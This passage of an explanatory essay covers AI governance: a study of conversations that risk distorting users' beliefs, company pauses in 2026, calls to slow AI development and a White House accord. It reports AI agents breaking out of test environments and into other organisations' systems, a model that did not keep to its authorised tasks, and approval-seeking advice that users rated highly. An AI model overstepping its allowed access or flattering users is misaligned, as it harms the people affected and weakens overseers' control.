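| Distorted beliefs | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 conversations. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would still have about 77,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships, and they rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers could not tell why.

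Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, as one would expect if real systems resembled Oberman's approval-seeking adviser. A developer who trained models on user ratings could therefore make the problem worse.

The study measured risk rather than actual harm, because Sharma and colleagues mostly could not see what people did after a conversation. An AI model classified the conversations, all of which came from one company's consumers. They also judged each conversation separately, which is a larger limitation for understanding the direction of technology. If Claude gave ten million people the same slightly one-sided account of nuclear power, public opinion might shift even though no single conversation would look severe.

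### The pauses of 2026

People can keep control of research they have largely delegated if they can stop it. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work after their agents broke out of test environments or into other organisations' systems.

| When | What the company stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
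| Summer | Anthropic: its riskier reinforcement learning environments, and outside tests of hacking ability | Several weeks for the training environments |
| September | OpenAI: other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Until it is confident in new safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October | Shelved |

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task, has produced much of the recent progress in AI agents, so stopping it is a real sacrifice. OpenAI also gave up a product it could have sold when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

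OpenAI's own figures show how little a partial stop may change. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, then its most advanced model, to more secure facilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59.2%. But researchers found other uses for the machines, and the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Astra-class models must have had roughly a quarter of the total beforehand, so the total fell by only about 2%.

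This substitution could be good or bad. If the researchers moved to safer models or to work on safeguards, the restriction changed the direction of their research as well as its pace. If they used the time to develop methods to apply to Astra later, it mostly changed the order of their work. OpenAI's figures do not show which happened, though OpenAI does say that most Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August tested safety and security improvements.

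A two-week pause is also small compared with the acceleration METR found. A company that works at twice its old pace and stops for two weeks still makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in 100 weeks.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety conditions for its work, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In June it called for a worldwide system to slow or pause the development of advanced AI, with ways to verify compliance. It argued that if one laboratory stopped alone, the main effect would be to change which laboratory was ahead.

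A company's lead over its rival gives it less time to pause when AI research speeds up. Suppose the lead equals the progress the rival used to make in six months. If the rival doubles its pace, the company can stop for only three months before it loses the lead. A policy that allows a company to pause only while it is ahead will therefore allow shorter pauses as research speeds up, which is when people might want longer ones.

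### Calls to slow down

By September, some of the people running this research were asking for a slower pace. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules while his company was describing how fast it was moving (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Employees at AI companies made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In an essay published on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries.

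Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others, and OpenAI promised to match it. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators are to have access to systems and data comparable to what Anthropic gives its own staff. They could tell the public much sooner if a company was taking too many risks. But an evaluator who can only report a danger still depends on somebody else to act on it.

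Other leaders disagreed about who should slow AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted laboratories to rely on independent evaluators and advisers. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and opposed new rules.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may still have an effect, since a company that dismissed its auditor would have to explain why. But it does not limit how fast the companies may develop AI, and Trump said that week that the United States would not slow down. In November his administration was still encouraging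 the companies to police themselves, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR collected its data from mid-August to late October, so Amodei published his appeal while Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as it had a year before. This can be called hypocrisy, but it is also consistent with wanting everyone to slow down and thinking it useless to go first. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public in November, after which its managers will have to answer to more people if they stop work that earns money.

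### Do the pauses show that people are in control?

An optimist can point out that when people at OpenAI and Anthropic decided to stop work, it stopped. No AI system prevented them, and no rival forced them to continue. They gave up training time and at least one product, which a determinist might have expected competition to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that, as their account of normal technology predicts, people found the faults in time to correct them.

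A pessimist can describe the same events as a few short interruptions. The companies chose when to stop, what counted as stopping and when it was safe to resume. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later. The pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence of what the companies would do about a serious danger that was not yet visible. The pauses also did not change the goal of automating AI research, which OpenAI still expects to reach in 2028.

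Both descriptions fit the record so far because none of the pauses lasted long enough for a company to lose its position. A pause that long would be a better test. If OpenAI had published its conditions for resuming work in advance, and kept to them for six months while a competitor overtook it, that would be strong evidence that people can stop when it matters. If it had resumed soon after a competitor's launch without meeting its conditions, the pessimist would be right about what limits a pause. Outsiders would need to judge whether the company had met the conditions, since its managers would be under pressure to think so.

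It would also help to know how the computing power freed by a pause is used. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, or about 12% counting only research driven by AI. Anthropic warns that this is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power. But if a pause raised that share to 20% and it stayed there afterwards, people would have changed the direction of research as well as its pace, whereas if it returned to 6% within a month, they would only have delayed the same research.

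The pauses are least informative about whether people outside the companies have control. A handful of executives decided on each pause, and the public learned of some only afterwards. Evidence of public control would require a government to order an unwilling company to stop, and the company to obey. A binding agreement between rivals would be weaker evidence, but it would show that they could escape a race that many of their leaders say is too fast.
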